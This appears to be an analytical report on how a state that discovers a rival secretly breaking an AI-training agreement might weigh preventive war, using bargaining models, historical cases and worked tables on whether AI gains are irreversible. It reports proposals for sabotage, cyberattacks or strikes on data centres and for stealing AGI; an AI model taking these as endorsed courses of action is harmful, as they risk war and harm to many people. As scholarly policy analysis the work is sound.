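# Discovered Cheating on AI Limits and the Incentive for Preventive War

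## The situation: an agreement, a secret programme and a late discovery

Discovered cheating on an AI agreement occurs when two rival states have agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), one of them secretly breaks the agreement, and the other finds out. The state that finds out must decide how to respond to a rival that has already gained from the breach and may gain more. One option is preventive war, which means fighting now, when no enemy attack is imminent, for fear of being weaker later. Most of what political scientists know about preventive war comes from cases about armies, railways and nuclear reactors. It is an open question how well their reasoning applies to AI, and whether it really leaves the deceived state no choice but to fight or accept the rival's gains.

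### The case in order

Two hostile states have nuclear weapons, and each has a second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive a first attack and could still destroy the attacker's cities. They sign an agreement to limit AI training, the computing process that turns data into a working model. For some years both seem to comply, but one of them, the cheater, is running a forbidden programme somewhere its rival does not look. The other, the finder, keeps to the terms, which slows its own work. Then the finder gets proof of the cheating, perhaps from a defector or from a jump in the cheater's abilities that permitted work cannot explain.

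By then, closing the secret site would not take away the models the cheater has trained or what its researchers have learned. If the finder had caught the programme in its first month, it could have resumed its own forbidden work and started roughly level. That remedy, reciprocal matching, looks much weaker when the discovery comes years late.

What counts as cheating depends on what the agreement limits. A ceiling on computing power would cap the number of advanced chips each state may run, or the size of its data centres, and breaking it would take a hidden building with a large electricity supply. A ceiling on training runs would cap the calculations used to train any one model. A state could exceed that cap inside a declared data centre by passing off the forbidden run as ordinary business. A ban on automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, would be harder still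 to check, because a state could break it by using lawful models on lawful chips for a forbidden purpose. Breaking this ban might also bring the fastest gains, if each improved system speeds up work on the next. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but how much this would accelerate AI capabilities is less clear.

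### What exists in late 2026

No treaty between the United States and China limits AI training. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. They also established a regular dialogue, which the White House said was "to exchange views on risks and benefits". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this phrase and a nearly identical Chinese one.

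Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement limits only how AI is used, so either state could train as large a model as it liked and still honour it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The two presidents also disagree on whether to go further. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

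The existing restrictions on computing power are American export controls. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing time, AsiaOne reported. China never agreed to those rules, so evading them would not be cheating as this report uses the word.

Proposals for limits have come from inside the AI industry. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. An agreement among laboratories would bind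 companies but not states, though a treaty could use the same design. Employees of AI companies have also asked governments to "pace" frontier AI development, in an open letter that Noahpinion discusses.

The agreement and its breach are hypothetical, but people in Washington already discuss using force against a rival's AI programme. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. Among other things, he recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how it would step in to keep China from building AGI.

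Press coverage focused more on military strikes than on the exercise. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes on a trailing state's options, which include sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war, and the French site Developpez.com translates this passage in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The same CNAS list also recommends that Washington open diplomatic channels with China on AI and prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

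Stokes considers an open race, in which the state that falls behind has no breach to complain of. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, sets out an argument that also assumes an open race. It holds that great powers will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence, through cyberattacks on data centres or strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs. Under an agreement, a state that discovers cheating also has a grievance that third countries can recognise, and the agreement may have held back its own programme while the cheater's went ahead.

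### Preventive and preemptive attack

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. Its logic is "better now than later", and preventers want war soon because they expect a worse one if they wait. Preemptors fear that the enemy is about to strike and want the advantage of moving first. On Levy's account, they do not want war but feel that they have no choice.

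If the finder bombs a data centre to stop the cheater from finishing a model that would make it much stronger in two years, the attack is preventive. Bombing the same building would be preemptive if the finder believed the cheater would use the model tomorrow to disable the finder's missiles. A preventive attack doesn't have to be a full war. Levy counts Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a preventive response.

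Germany in 1914 is a hard case for this distinction. Its military leaders were confident that for years to come they could win a war against Russia alone. But Russia was due to complete its army reforms and modernise its railways by 1917, and after that they feared they might lose a two-front war against Russia and France, which gave them a preventive motive. Yet German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, so the war began as a preemptive war would, with Germany facing a neighbour that was visibly preparing to fight. Levy, following the historian Fritz Fischer, still treats the German motive as preventive. On this reading, German leaders wanted the war and waited so that Russia would be blamed.

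One way to test the reading is to ask what Germany would have done if Russia had called off its mobilisation. If Germany was acting preemptively, it would have been relieved, whereas if it wanted a preventive war, it would have lost its excuse but still had its reason to fight. The distinction therefore depends on motive rather than the order of events, and the case stays partly open because historians still dispute Fischer's view of German motives. A finder that wanted war could similarly provoke the cheater into a threatening move and then call its own attack preemptive.

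Levy would accept the label "preventive war" without reservation if a preventive motive were enough by itself to cause a war, but can think of no such war. When Israel attacked Egypt in 1956, it feared the effect of Egypt's purchase of Czech arms, but other conditions were also necessary. Israeli leaders believed that a second round of fighting was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms from France or the United States. A finder that sees its power declining likewise has a motive for war, but whether it fights will also depend on other conditions.

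### Power, and why war is a puzzle

In the formal theory of war, a state's power is what it could expect to get by fighting. Chips and warheads matter only to the extent that they change that expectation. A state that would do well in a war can demand more in peace, because its rival has to offer it at least what it would win by force. A power shift is a change in what each side could expect from a war, which also changes what it can demand in peace.

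This definition leads to a puzzle. Suppose the finder and the cheater dispute something worth 100. Each would win a war with probability 0.5, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 40 to each side (half of 100, less 10). Any peaceful split that gives the finder between 40 and 60 leaves both at least as well off as a war would.

The result does not depend on the numbers. Set the value of the prize at 1, let *p* be the finder's chance of winning, and let *c* and *k* be the value that war would destroy for the finder and the cheater. The finder will accept any share above *p* − *c*, and the cheater will concede any share below *p* + *k*. The distance between those limits is *c* + *k*, the total that war would destroy. Since war always destroys something, there is always a bargain that both sides prefer to war, at least if they agree about the odds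 and can divide the prize.

The puzzle is greater between nuclear powers. If each side's losses from war rise from 10 to 60, war is worth −10 to both, so the side that discovered the cheating would do better to hand over the entire prize than to fight.

If a secret programme cuts the finder's chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.3, and costs are again 10, war is worth 20 to the finder and 60 to the cheater. The peaceful splits that both sides prefer to war now give the finder between 20 and 40, and 40 is the least it would have accepted before. The theory still predicts a bargain, though a worse one for the finder, because war is as wasteful as before.

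A commitment problem can break the bargain. Both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them cannot bind itself to keep the deal once it is stronger. Levy describes this as one of only two or three paths to war between unitary rational actors, and credits James Fearon and Robert Powell with the formal work. The danger arises, roughly, when the coming shift in power is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

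Levy, however, doubts that a single measure of power can capture the link between power shifts and war, because states have feared different things. Germany in 1914 worried about the army that Russia would have by 1917. Japan in 1941 worried about its shortage of resources and America's economic strength. A lead in AI could matter through weapons or economic growth, and on very different timescales. Stokes argues in the CNAS report that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply the technology, which could sometimes prove unworkable. Discovering a forbidden model therefore does not by itself show that power is shifting.

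### The claim under examination

The case for thinking that the finder has only two choices runs as follows.

1. The cheater's secret programme has shifted power in its favour.
2. Reciprocal matching cannot undo the shift.
3. The cheater cannot credibly promise restraint.
4. Force can still stop the shift, at a cost the finder could bear.
5. No other response would do.

Therefore the finder must acquiesce or attack.

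Acquiescing here means living with the cheater's gains, without using force and without any remedy that removes them. A state that acquiesces may still protest and let relations cool.

Premise 5 alone logically implies the conclusion. Matching and a negotiated promise are listed separately because a finder would try them first and because they might fail for different reasons. Under premise 1, the finder has something to lose. If that is false, the finder loses little by acquiescing and there is hardly a dilemma. Under premise 4, attack is still possible, and without it the finder has no choice left. The conclusion is only that the finder must acquiesce or attack, so a case for war would also have to show that attacking is better.

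Each premise can fail separately, and the sections below test them all. In the older literature, Levy writes that states are more likely to respond with force when they expect a power shift to last, and that Britain's belief in the mid-1930s that Germany's gains would be temporary was critical to its policy of appeasement. The premise about matching is therefore partly about whether the shift will last. The value of a strike depends on how soon the target could rebuild, so a strike that delays it by only a few years may not be worth the risk. Levy also lists other ways to forestall a decline, including covert action, new armaments, allies and economic revival. If any of these worked for the state that discovered the cheating, that would count against premise 5.

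Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension, because the cheating has already shifted power, yet force is supposed to stop the shift. Both can be true only if the shift has two parts. The completed shift is the power the finder had lost by the day of discovery, and the remaining shift is the power it will still lose if it does nothing. A preventive attack aims to stop the remaining shift, but the finder would have to launch it after the completed shift had already weakened its position. The later the discovery, the weaker that position and the less there may be left to prevent.

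## Why a shift in power can make rational states fight

Rival states bargain repeatedly over borders, trade and influence, and terms that suit both now may later suit only one. Earlier writers had argued that a declining state may rationally attack a rising one. But *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) pointed out that they had mostly not asked why the two states could not agree on a series of deals over several years that would leave both better off than fighting.

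The rising state wants such deals because it would have to fight a war now while it is still weak. But because of the commitment problem, it can credibly offer only what it controls today. If those concessions do not make up for the worse terms the declining state will face later, the declining state does better by attacking. *Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence and concludes that such a race adds significantly to the risk of war.

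### The condition for war

Suppose the finder and the cheater divide a stake worth 1 every year, forever. Both value a benefit next year at *d* times the same benefit now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. The whole stream is then worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*).

If the finder fights this year, it wins with probability *p*₁. If it waits, the cheater's programme matures and the finder's chance changes to *p*₂ for good. A war settles the matter permanently, so the winner takes the whole stake in every later year and the loser gets nothing. War also costs the finder *c* a year, whoever wins. Fighting now is therefore worth this much to the finder:

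(*p*₁ − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

If the finder waits, the cheater can give up at most the whole of this year's stake, which is worth 1. From next year the cheater is stronger, and it will concede only enough to keep the finder from fighting. That is what a war would then be worth to the finder, (*p*₂ − *c*)/(1 − *d*), and because it comes a year later the finder multiplies it by *d*. The best peace available is worth:

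1 + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

The finder attacks if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and collecting terms gives the condition for war:

*p*₁ − *d*·*p*₂ > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*)

Fearon's own inequality is the same condition, written in terms of the rising state's odds of winning and with the cost of war as a single sum.

If *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, the threshold on the right is 0.12. Suppose the finder's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3. The left side is then 0.6 − 0.27 = 0.33, so the finder attacks. Comparing the totals gives the same result, since war now is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4 and the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.1/0.1 = 1.9. If the chance will fall only to 0.55, the left side is 0.105, just under the threshold, and peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.35/0.1 = 4.15, slightly more than war. If the chance will not change, the left side is (1 − *d*)*p*₁, which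 can never reach the threshold, so there is no war.

The break-even point is a later chance of about 0.53, so a fall of seven percentage points is enough to cause a war that costs the finder a fifth of the stake every year. Such a small fall is enough because the cost of war hardly restrains the finder here. Next year's deal will leave it exactly as well off as a war fought next year, so it will in effect bear the cost of war even if it never fights. Attacking now only means bearing that cost a year earlier. Raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore lifts the threshold from 0.12 to just 0.13.

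The formula holds only if the finder could still credibly threaten war next year, which requires *p*₂ to be at least as large as *c*. If *p*₂ is smaller than *c*, the cheater does not have to concede anything later, and waiting is worth at most this year's stake. If *c* is larger than *p*₁, as it may well be between nuclear powers, no shift in power can make an attack worthwhile.

### Who keeps the savings from peace

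Peace also spares the cheater the cost of a war. If that cost is *k* a year, peace saves the two states *c* + *k* every year. In Fearon's calculation, the rising state keeps all of these savings because he assumes that it makes the demands. If the finder could keep them instead, the cheater would take only what it could get by fighting, and the finder would receive *p*₂ + *k* a year instead of *p*₂ − *c*. If *k* is also 0.2, the comparison changes considerably.

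| Finder's chance of winning | War now | Best peace if the cheater keeps the savings | Best peace if the finder keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.55 | 4 | 4.15 | 7.75 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 4 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 3.7 |

In the middle row, the finder attacks if the cheater will be able to dictate terms, but keeps the peace if it expects to dictate them itself. The finder attacks in both cases only in the bottom row.

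*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) gives a test that does not depend on who makes the offers. It adds what the declining state could secure by fighting now to what the rising state could secure by fighting next year, discounted to today's value. If the sum exceeds the total to be divided, no peaceful settlement can satisfy both states. In the example, the total is 10. If the finder's chance of winning falls to 0.3, the two amounts are 4 and 4.5, which leaves room for a deal. If it falls to 0.1, they are 4 and 6.3, and war follows under any bargaining procedure. By an equivalent test in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the surplus from avoiding a fight.

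So war depends on who will be able to set the terms across a wide middle range, from a later chance of 0.53 down to about 0.13. Fearon's assumption suits a cheater whose programme has put it well ahead, but it is less suited to one that still needs the finder's markets or goodwill.

### Promises nobody enforces

The argument so far depends on there being no authority that could hold the stronger state to its word. It applies even when both states know the odds and understand each other's motives perfectly, as they do in Fearon's model. The declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if it has no fear that its rival will ever attack. Fearon uses the 1991 war over Kuwait as an example. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great bargaining leverage because the United States relied on oil.

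Similarly, before 1914 Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, it would have pursued a somewhat more aggressive policy whatever its wider ambitions were, and Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with it. On this view, even if a state caught cheating on AI limits sincerely wants peace, that does not much reassure the state that caught it, because a peaceful cheater will still ask for more when it can get more.

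Patient states can sustain cooperation when they play the same game repeatedly, because a state that breaks its word today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Powell argues in the 2004 article that a power shift changes the game, so that the weaker state's threat to retaliate loses force just when the stronger state is tempted to break its promise.

Even when states fight over a prize that cannot be shared, as supremacy in AI might seem to be, the underlying problem is that no one can enforce an agreement between them. Powell points out that two states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. They do not do this because the loser of the draw could still go to war.

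Better information does not solve the problem and may bring war closer. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. The British government was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the government became increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. A state with full proof of another's secret AI programme may likewise conclude that no deal will last.

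### States as single actors

The state that discovers the cheating is a government with factions, voters and generals, whereas Fearon concedes that he is explaining the behaviour of states that act as one rational person. He thinks leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others bear its costs are very important in practice, and leaves them out only to isolate a different cause.

Powell's 2006 article models a ruling faction that has to share the state's income with its domestic opponents and is more likely to stay in office if it wins a war. Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If each state acted as a single actor, both would prefer any deal that gives this state between 0.48 and 0.68 to war. Now suppose the faction in power takes four-fifths of whatever the state gets, and the faction out of power gets the rest. The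 rulers have a 0.5 chance of keeping office if they make peace and a 0.9 chance if they fight and win. Fighting is then worth about 0.36 to them, and since they can expect only half of any peaceful settlement, they need one that gives the state 0.71. The other side will not accept more than 0.68, so the states fight even though power between them has not shifted.

Domestic politics can also restrain a state for which the formula predicts war. Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* argues that authoritarian dominant powers in decline have preferred preventive war, but that no democracy has ever started one against a rising challenger. Democracies have instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. The claim concerns dominant powers in decline and looks weaker for other states. *Putin's Preventive War*, which interprets Russia's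 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a preventive war, also counts the 1956 attack on Egypt by Israel, a democracy, as one.

### Fast shifts and slow ones

In the worked example, the finder loses half its chance of winning in a single year, but armies and economies rarely change that quickly. Powell admits in the 2004 article that shifts due to uneven economic growth look too small to cause war through this mechanism. He finds the best direct evidence for the mechanism in legislatures, where a weak party that happens to win a majority can expect to lose power at the next election. Such parties tend to lock in their policies while they can, even when doing so hurts them somewhat.

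Krainin (2015) shows, however, that a relatively slow shift can also cause war if it persists, though the war may come only after a delay. Suppose, in Powell's test, that the finder and the cheater are more patient, with *d* = 0.99, so that everything they will ever divide is worth 100 today. War still costs each of them 0.2 a year. A finder with a 0.6 chance of victory could secure 40 by fighting now. If its chance falls by 0.05 a year, it will be 0.1 in ten years, and the cheater could then secure 70 by fighting, which is worth about 63 today. The two claims add up to 103, more than there is to divide, so the states cannot stay at peace throughout.

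No single year of that decline looks dangerous. Over the first year alone, the two claims total about 65, far below 100. The result also depends heavily on patience. With *d* = 0.9, the same ten-year decline passes the test easily. A finder whose leaders look only a few years ahead might tolerate a slow decline but still fight over a sudden one.

### Whether war stops the shift

The calculation also assumes that the winner of a war keeps the whole stake forever. Few wars end like that, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting could solve a commitment problem without destroying one of the states. If the defeated cheater survives, keeps its scientists and starts again, the finder faces the same problem as before, on top of its losses from the war. The calculation then overstates the value of war now, the first term in the comparison.

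The declining state's military strategy also matters. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, studied twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. He argues that war was likely when the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, roughly a plan to win quickly by movement, and that the shift passed peacefully when it had an attrition strategy and expected to wear its opponent down. Twelve cases are too few to prove this, but the pattern fits the condition for war because a quick victory makes *c* smaller.

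If victory is decisive, the winner no longer has to pay for the forces that kept its rival in check, a saving that the basic model leaves out. According to Powell's 2006 article, this saving can make war attractive even when power is not shifting and deterrence works. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

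### Bargaining over power itself

In the example, the cheater would do far better if it could give up five-sixths of its new advantage in a way the finder believed. Suppose it held its programme back so that the finder's chance of winning fell only to 0.55 instead of 0.3. The finder would then accept a peace worth 4, and the cheater would get the other 6, whereas a war would leave it with 2.

Fearon saw this possibility. He suggests that the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains, reduced the rivals' incentive for preventive war. In 2011 the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux generalized the idea, proving that when both sides know the relevant facts, shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over the sources of their power. If two states that know the relevant facts still fight a preventive war,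 something must have made that negotiation impossible or not worthwhile.

States may fail to reach a peaceful bargain when the source of power comes in large pieces. Fearon found that two states bargaining over territory will avoid war, even though each concession weakens the side that makes it, as long as small transfers change the military odds only slightly. A mountain pass or a strategic river doesn't meet this condition, since whoever gets it gains a great deal at once. In Fearon's model, any such jump in the odds can lead patient states to war, but Powell shows that this results only from how Fearon counts costs. If war destroys a fifth of all future benefits, the chance of victory has to jump by at least 0.25, for instance from 0.4 to 0.65, before war is certain. Distrust about later demands can have a similar effect. When Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands in 1939, the Finns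 refused partly because they believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

New weapons create a further difficulty. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, consider a rising state that offers territory or other resources before its weapon is ready. The transfer changes the starting balance, but the weapon is still coming, so the declining state will soon ask for more. If the weapon's effects are large, the necessary transfers would threaten the rising state's survival. The rising state could instead agree not to build the weapon, but Bas and Coe assume that the other side could not monitor this promise well enough to prevent cheating. The finder and the cheater had this kind of agreement and the cheater broke it, so a new bargain over AI capability would need some way to deal with the risk of another breach.

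### When a new weapon spreads

A weapons programme differs from a growing economy in that nobody knows when it will succeed. Bas and Coe build this uncertainty into the theory. In the case closest to the standard model, one state has a new weapon, and each year its rival has some chance of acquiring it.

Suppose the state with the weapon would win a war with probability 0.8 now and 0.3 once its rival has the weapon too, with *d* = 0.9 and war costing each side 0.2 a year. The rival can offer at most the entire stake until its programme succeeds. If the chance of success is 20 per cent a year, this offer is worth about 6.8 to the state, against 6 for war, so peace holds. At 60 per cent, the offer is worth only about 5.8 and the state attacks. The state switches from peace to attack at about 44 per cent. But if it expects its probability of winning to fall by less than the two sides' combined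 annual cost of war, here 0.4, it will not attack even if its rival is certain to succeed next year.

Bas and Coe see this logic in the Musket Wars. In the early nineteenth century, European traders brought muskets to the Maori tribes of northern New Zealand, who then attacked tribes further south that had none. The fighting lasted almost thirty years and, by some estimates, killed or otherwise removed more than a quarter of the Maori population. Bas and Coe argue that the northern tribes attacked because they expected their advantage to be temporary, since traders would soon reach other tribes. But the northern tribes may also have attacked simply because muskets made plunder and conquest easier.

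War can start even before either side has the weapon. Each state may fear that the other will get it first, and that whoever does will attack to protect its monopoly. Under a lasting peace, a weakened state might still keep part of what war would have destroyed, but a state that expects war anyway cannot count on that share, so it has more reason to fight now. This effect cannot arise in Fearon's model, because power there shifts toward only one side, and that side does not want to fight while its position is improving.

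Bas and Coe use the Six-Day War of 1967 as their example. On one recent reading, Israel struck Egypt's air force partly because it feared that Egypt would attack Israel's unfinished nuclear programme, though many historians dispute this. Bas and Coe also expect wars at such an early stage to be rare when states do not know what the next major technology will be, because most new weapons change the balance of power only modestly.

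A rival programme's chance of success usually rises as the work advances. The motive for war rises with it and is strongest just before the rival succeeds. Until then a state may sensibly put off fighting, though it risks letting the rival succeed early. The rival has good reason to hide its progress, because a state that could follow the work step by step could wait until the last moment to attack, while one that has to guess may miss that moment.

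This may help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, although high officials in the Truman administration seriously considered a preventive war. American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet nuclear test by about 1953, but it came in 1949. Other scholars argue that the United States had demobilised and was too weak in Europe to fight, or that Americans would not have accepted an unprovoked attack. Bas and Coe note, however, that the country rebuilt its forces in about two years once the Korean War began, so it could have prepared earlier if it had thought the matter urgent. They accept that their model cannot show which explanation is right.

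The model predicts peace once both states have the weapon and no other new technology is on the way. The state that lost its monopoly must accept worse terms than before, but it expects no further decline, so it has no reason to start a preventive war.

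## Irreversible gains: why matching the cheater may not restore the balance

No court enforces arms agreements between great powers, so each side complies partly because it expects the other to match any violation. If one state builds forbidden missiles, the other will build them too, and the first will have lost the agreement without gaining an advantage. If matching always worked, a state that discovered cheating would have little reason to consider war.

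Matching restores the balance only if the finder discovers the breach while the cheater's gain is still small and responds in a way that takes that gain away.

A short calculation shows how much each condition matters. Suppose the agreement is worth *b* a year to the cheater, compared with an open race, and cheating brings it an extra *g* a year. The finder discovers the breach after *T* years and resumes the forbidden work, which ends the agreement for good. As before, a benefit next year is worth *d* times the same benefit now. If the finder's response removes the gain, the cheater collects *g* for *T* years and then loses *b* in every later year. Cheating does not pay as long as:

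*g*(1 − *d*ᵀ) < *b*·*d*ᵀ

If the gain outlasts the response, the cheater collects *g* forever, and the condition becomes much stricter:

*g* < *b*·*d*ᵀ

With *d* = 0.9 and *b* = 1, the agreement can withstand these temptations:

| Time until discovery | Largest *g* if matching removes the gain | Largest *g* if the gain is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 0.9 |
| 5 years | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| 10 years | 0.54 | 0.35 |

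Early discovery makes an agreement very robust if the cheater's gain can be removed, but if the gain is permanent, even catching the cheater within a year can deter only a small temptation to cheat.

The calculation also assumes that the cheater would be worse off without the agreement. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and a hurried path to AGI. They tend to hurry if they expect to gain more from being first than they fear losing through haste. For such a country, *b* may be close to zero, so a return to open racing would hardly punish it. If the countries fear the risks more, cooperation becomes more stable, but a finder that matches the cheater exposes itself to the same risks.

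Repeated play does not always help states cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US–China race, and in its models both repetition and the prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough strengthen the incentive to compete.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked on this problem when a nuclear test ban was still a proposal and much of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined why the risk of detection might not deter a state unless it also feared consequences that would outweigh its gain. He returned to the problem a year later in an article titled "After Detection—What?"

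Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Restorative measures aim to return to the military situation that existed before the agreement. Under a test ban, for example, the injured state would resume testing. Punitive measures go further, because the injured state treats the breach as evidence of aggressive intent, abandons negotiated restraint and spends more on its forces. The cheater may then end up weaker in the long run than if it had complied.

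A cheater that expects no response beyond restoring the balance has little to fear. If nobody notices the breach, the cheater gets ahead, and if somebody does, the two sides are back where they started. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the calculation above, *b* is zero for this cheater. But the two sides end up even only if restoration works, and if the gain is irreversible, the cheater stays ahead after it is caught.

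Punishment is a better deterrent, but it demands what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which must pay for a larger defence and risk a more intense military competition. He doubted that states would do this. He expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought that an injured government might not want to endanger more important policies over a breach that had already happened, and that people around the world would soon forget it.

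Forty years later, Roberts compared this pessimism with the record. By then the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with their own procedures for handling suspected breaches. Yet Roberts found few cases of a violator returning to compliance, except after a change of regime, as in Russia. The main unresolved cases were Iraq and North Korea, relatively isolated states that faced much stronger opponents. A state that caught a nuclear-armed equal cheating would probably have less leverage than those opponents had.

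Roberts also describes a case where matching the cheater made no sense. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 and saw little deterrent value in threatening to retaliate with them, so it was not going to rebuild its arsenal in response to Russian breaches of the biological weapons ban. A state that agreed to limit AI because it feared losing control of the technology would be in a similar position, since resuming the forbidden work would add to that danger.

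### What makes a gain irreversible

People may call a cheater's gain irreversible when they mean any of four things:

- The gain is large, so the cheater is far ahead on the day of discovery.
- The gain survives a return to compliance. The cheater stops the forbidden work, the finder continues to keep the terms, and the cheater is still ahead.
- The gain persists in a race. Both states do the forbidden work, and the cheater's lead does not shrink.
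- The gain widens by itself. Both states race with similar resources, but the cheater's lead grows because its better AI speeds up its research.

A large gain can still be reversible. A hidden data centre might give the cheater a great deal of extra computing power, but the cheater loses that power if it shuts the data centre down, and the state that discovers the cheating could build a data centre of its own.

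Trained models and researchers' knowledge, by contrast, outlast the site that produced them. The cheater can copy a model's files, so it would keep the model after returning to compliance unless inspectors could verify that it had destroyed every copy, a remedy discussed in a later section.

The cheater might even be able to keep improving its models. Developers first put a model through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and then train it further to reason and carry out tasks. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose pretraining had made them equally good at predicting text, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose over time, about 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models. If the same holds for a secret programme, a cheater that stopped all new pretraining could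 still advance at roughly half speed. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The study also compares different models released at different times, so it does not directly show how far a developer could improve one old model.

A gain can survive a return to compliance and still disappear if the other side races to catch up. In 1945 the United States knew how to build an atomic bomb and could not have unlearned it, but its monopoly ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. Compliance and racing both fail to restore the balance only when the gain would persist through either one. If the gain also grows by itself, the state that discovered the cheating falls further behind every year, even if it matches the cheater.

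### A lead of twelve months

Suppose capability doubles every six months in any state that does the forbidden work. The agreement holds both states at a level of 1. The cheater breaks it a year before the finder discovers the breach, so by then the cheater's capability has doubled twice, to 4.

"Restoration" could now mean two things. Roberts describes it as a return to the situation before the agreement, which would put both states at 1. Iklé's 1960 study describes it as the situation that would have existed without an agreement, in which both states would have raced for the past year and reached 4. The finder achieves neither by resuming work, because it starts at 1 while its rival is at 4.

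What happens over the following year depends on how the two states respond and how AI progress works:

| After discovery | Cheater a year later | Finder a year later | Cheater's level divided by finder's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| The cheater stops while the finder catches up | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Both race with equal growth | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race, and growth rises with capability | 32 | 4 | 8 |
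| Both race, and returns diminish | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Both race, and the cheater's methods keep leaking | 16 | 16 | 1 |

If both sides grow at the same rate, the cheater keeps its fourfold lead for as long as the race lasts. Matching the cheater's growth stops the side that discovered the cheating from falling further behind in relative terms, but it never removes the cheater's gain.

The lead widens if growth speeds up as capability rises. Suppose AI above level 4 speeds up research, so that the cheater's next three doublings take five, four and three months. The cheater reaches 32 within the year, while the finder reaches 4. The finder is still a year behind, since it will pass through the same levels on the same schedule, but a year's delay now amounts to three doublings instead of two. Doubling times could not keep shrinking by a month each time, because after two more doublings the next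 would take no time.

Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, shrinking the cheater's lead even though the finder is again a year behind throughout. If doubling from 4 to 8 takes a year and doubling from 8 to 16 takes two, the cheater's lead is twofold after one year and about 1.4-fold after two.

Leaks can close the gap altogether. Suppose the finder can double its capability every three months when it has the cheater's methods to copy. It would then catch up after a year, provided that it kept learning what the cheater was doing. A single theft on the day of discovery would help it only as far as level 4, which it would reach in six months. The cheater would be at level 8 by then, and if both grew at the same rate afterward, its lead would stay twofold.

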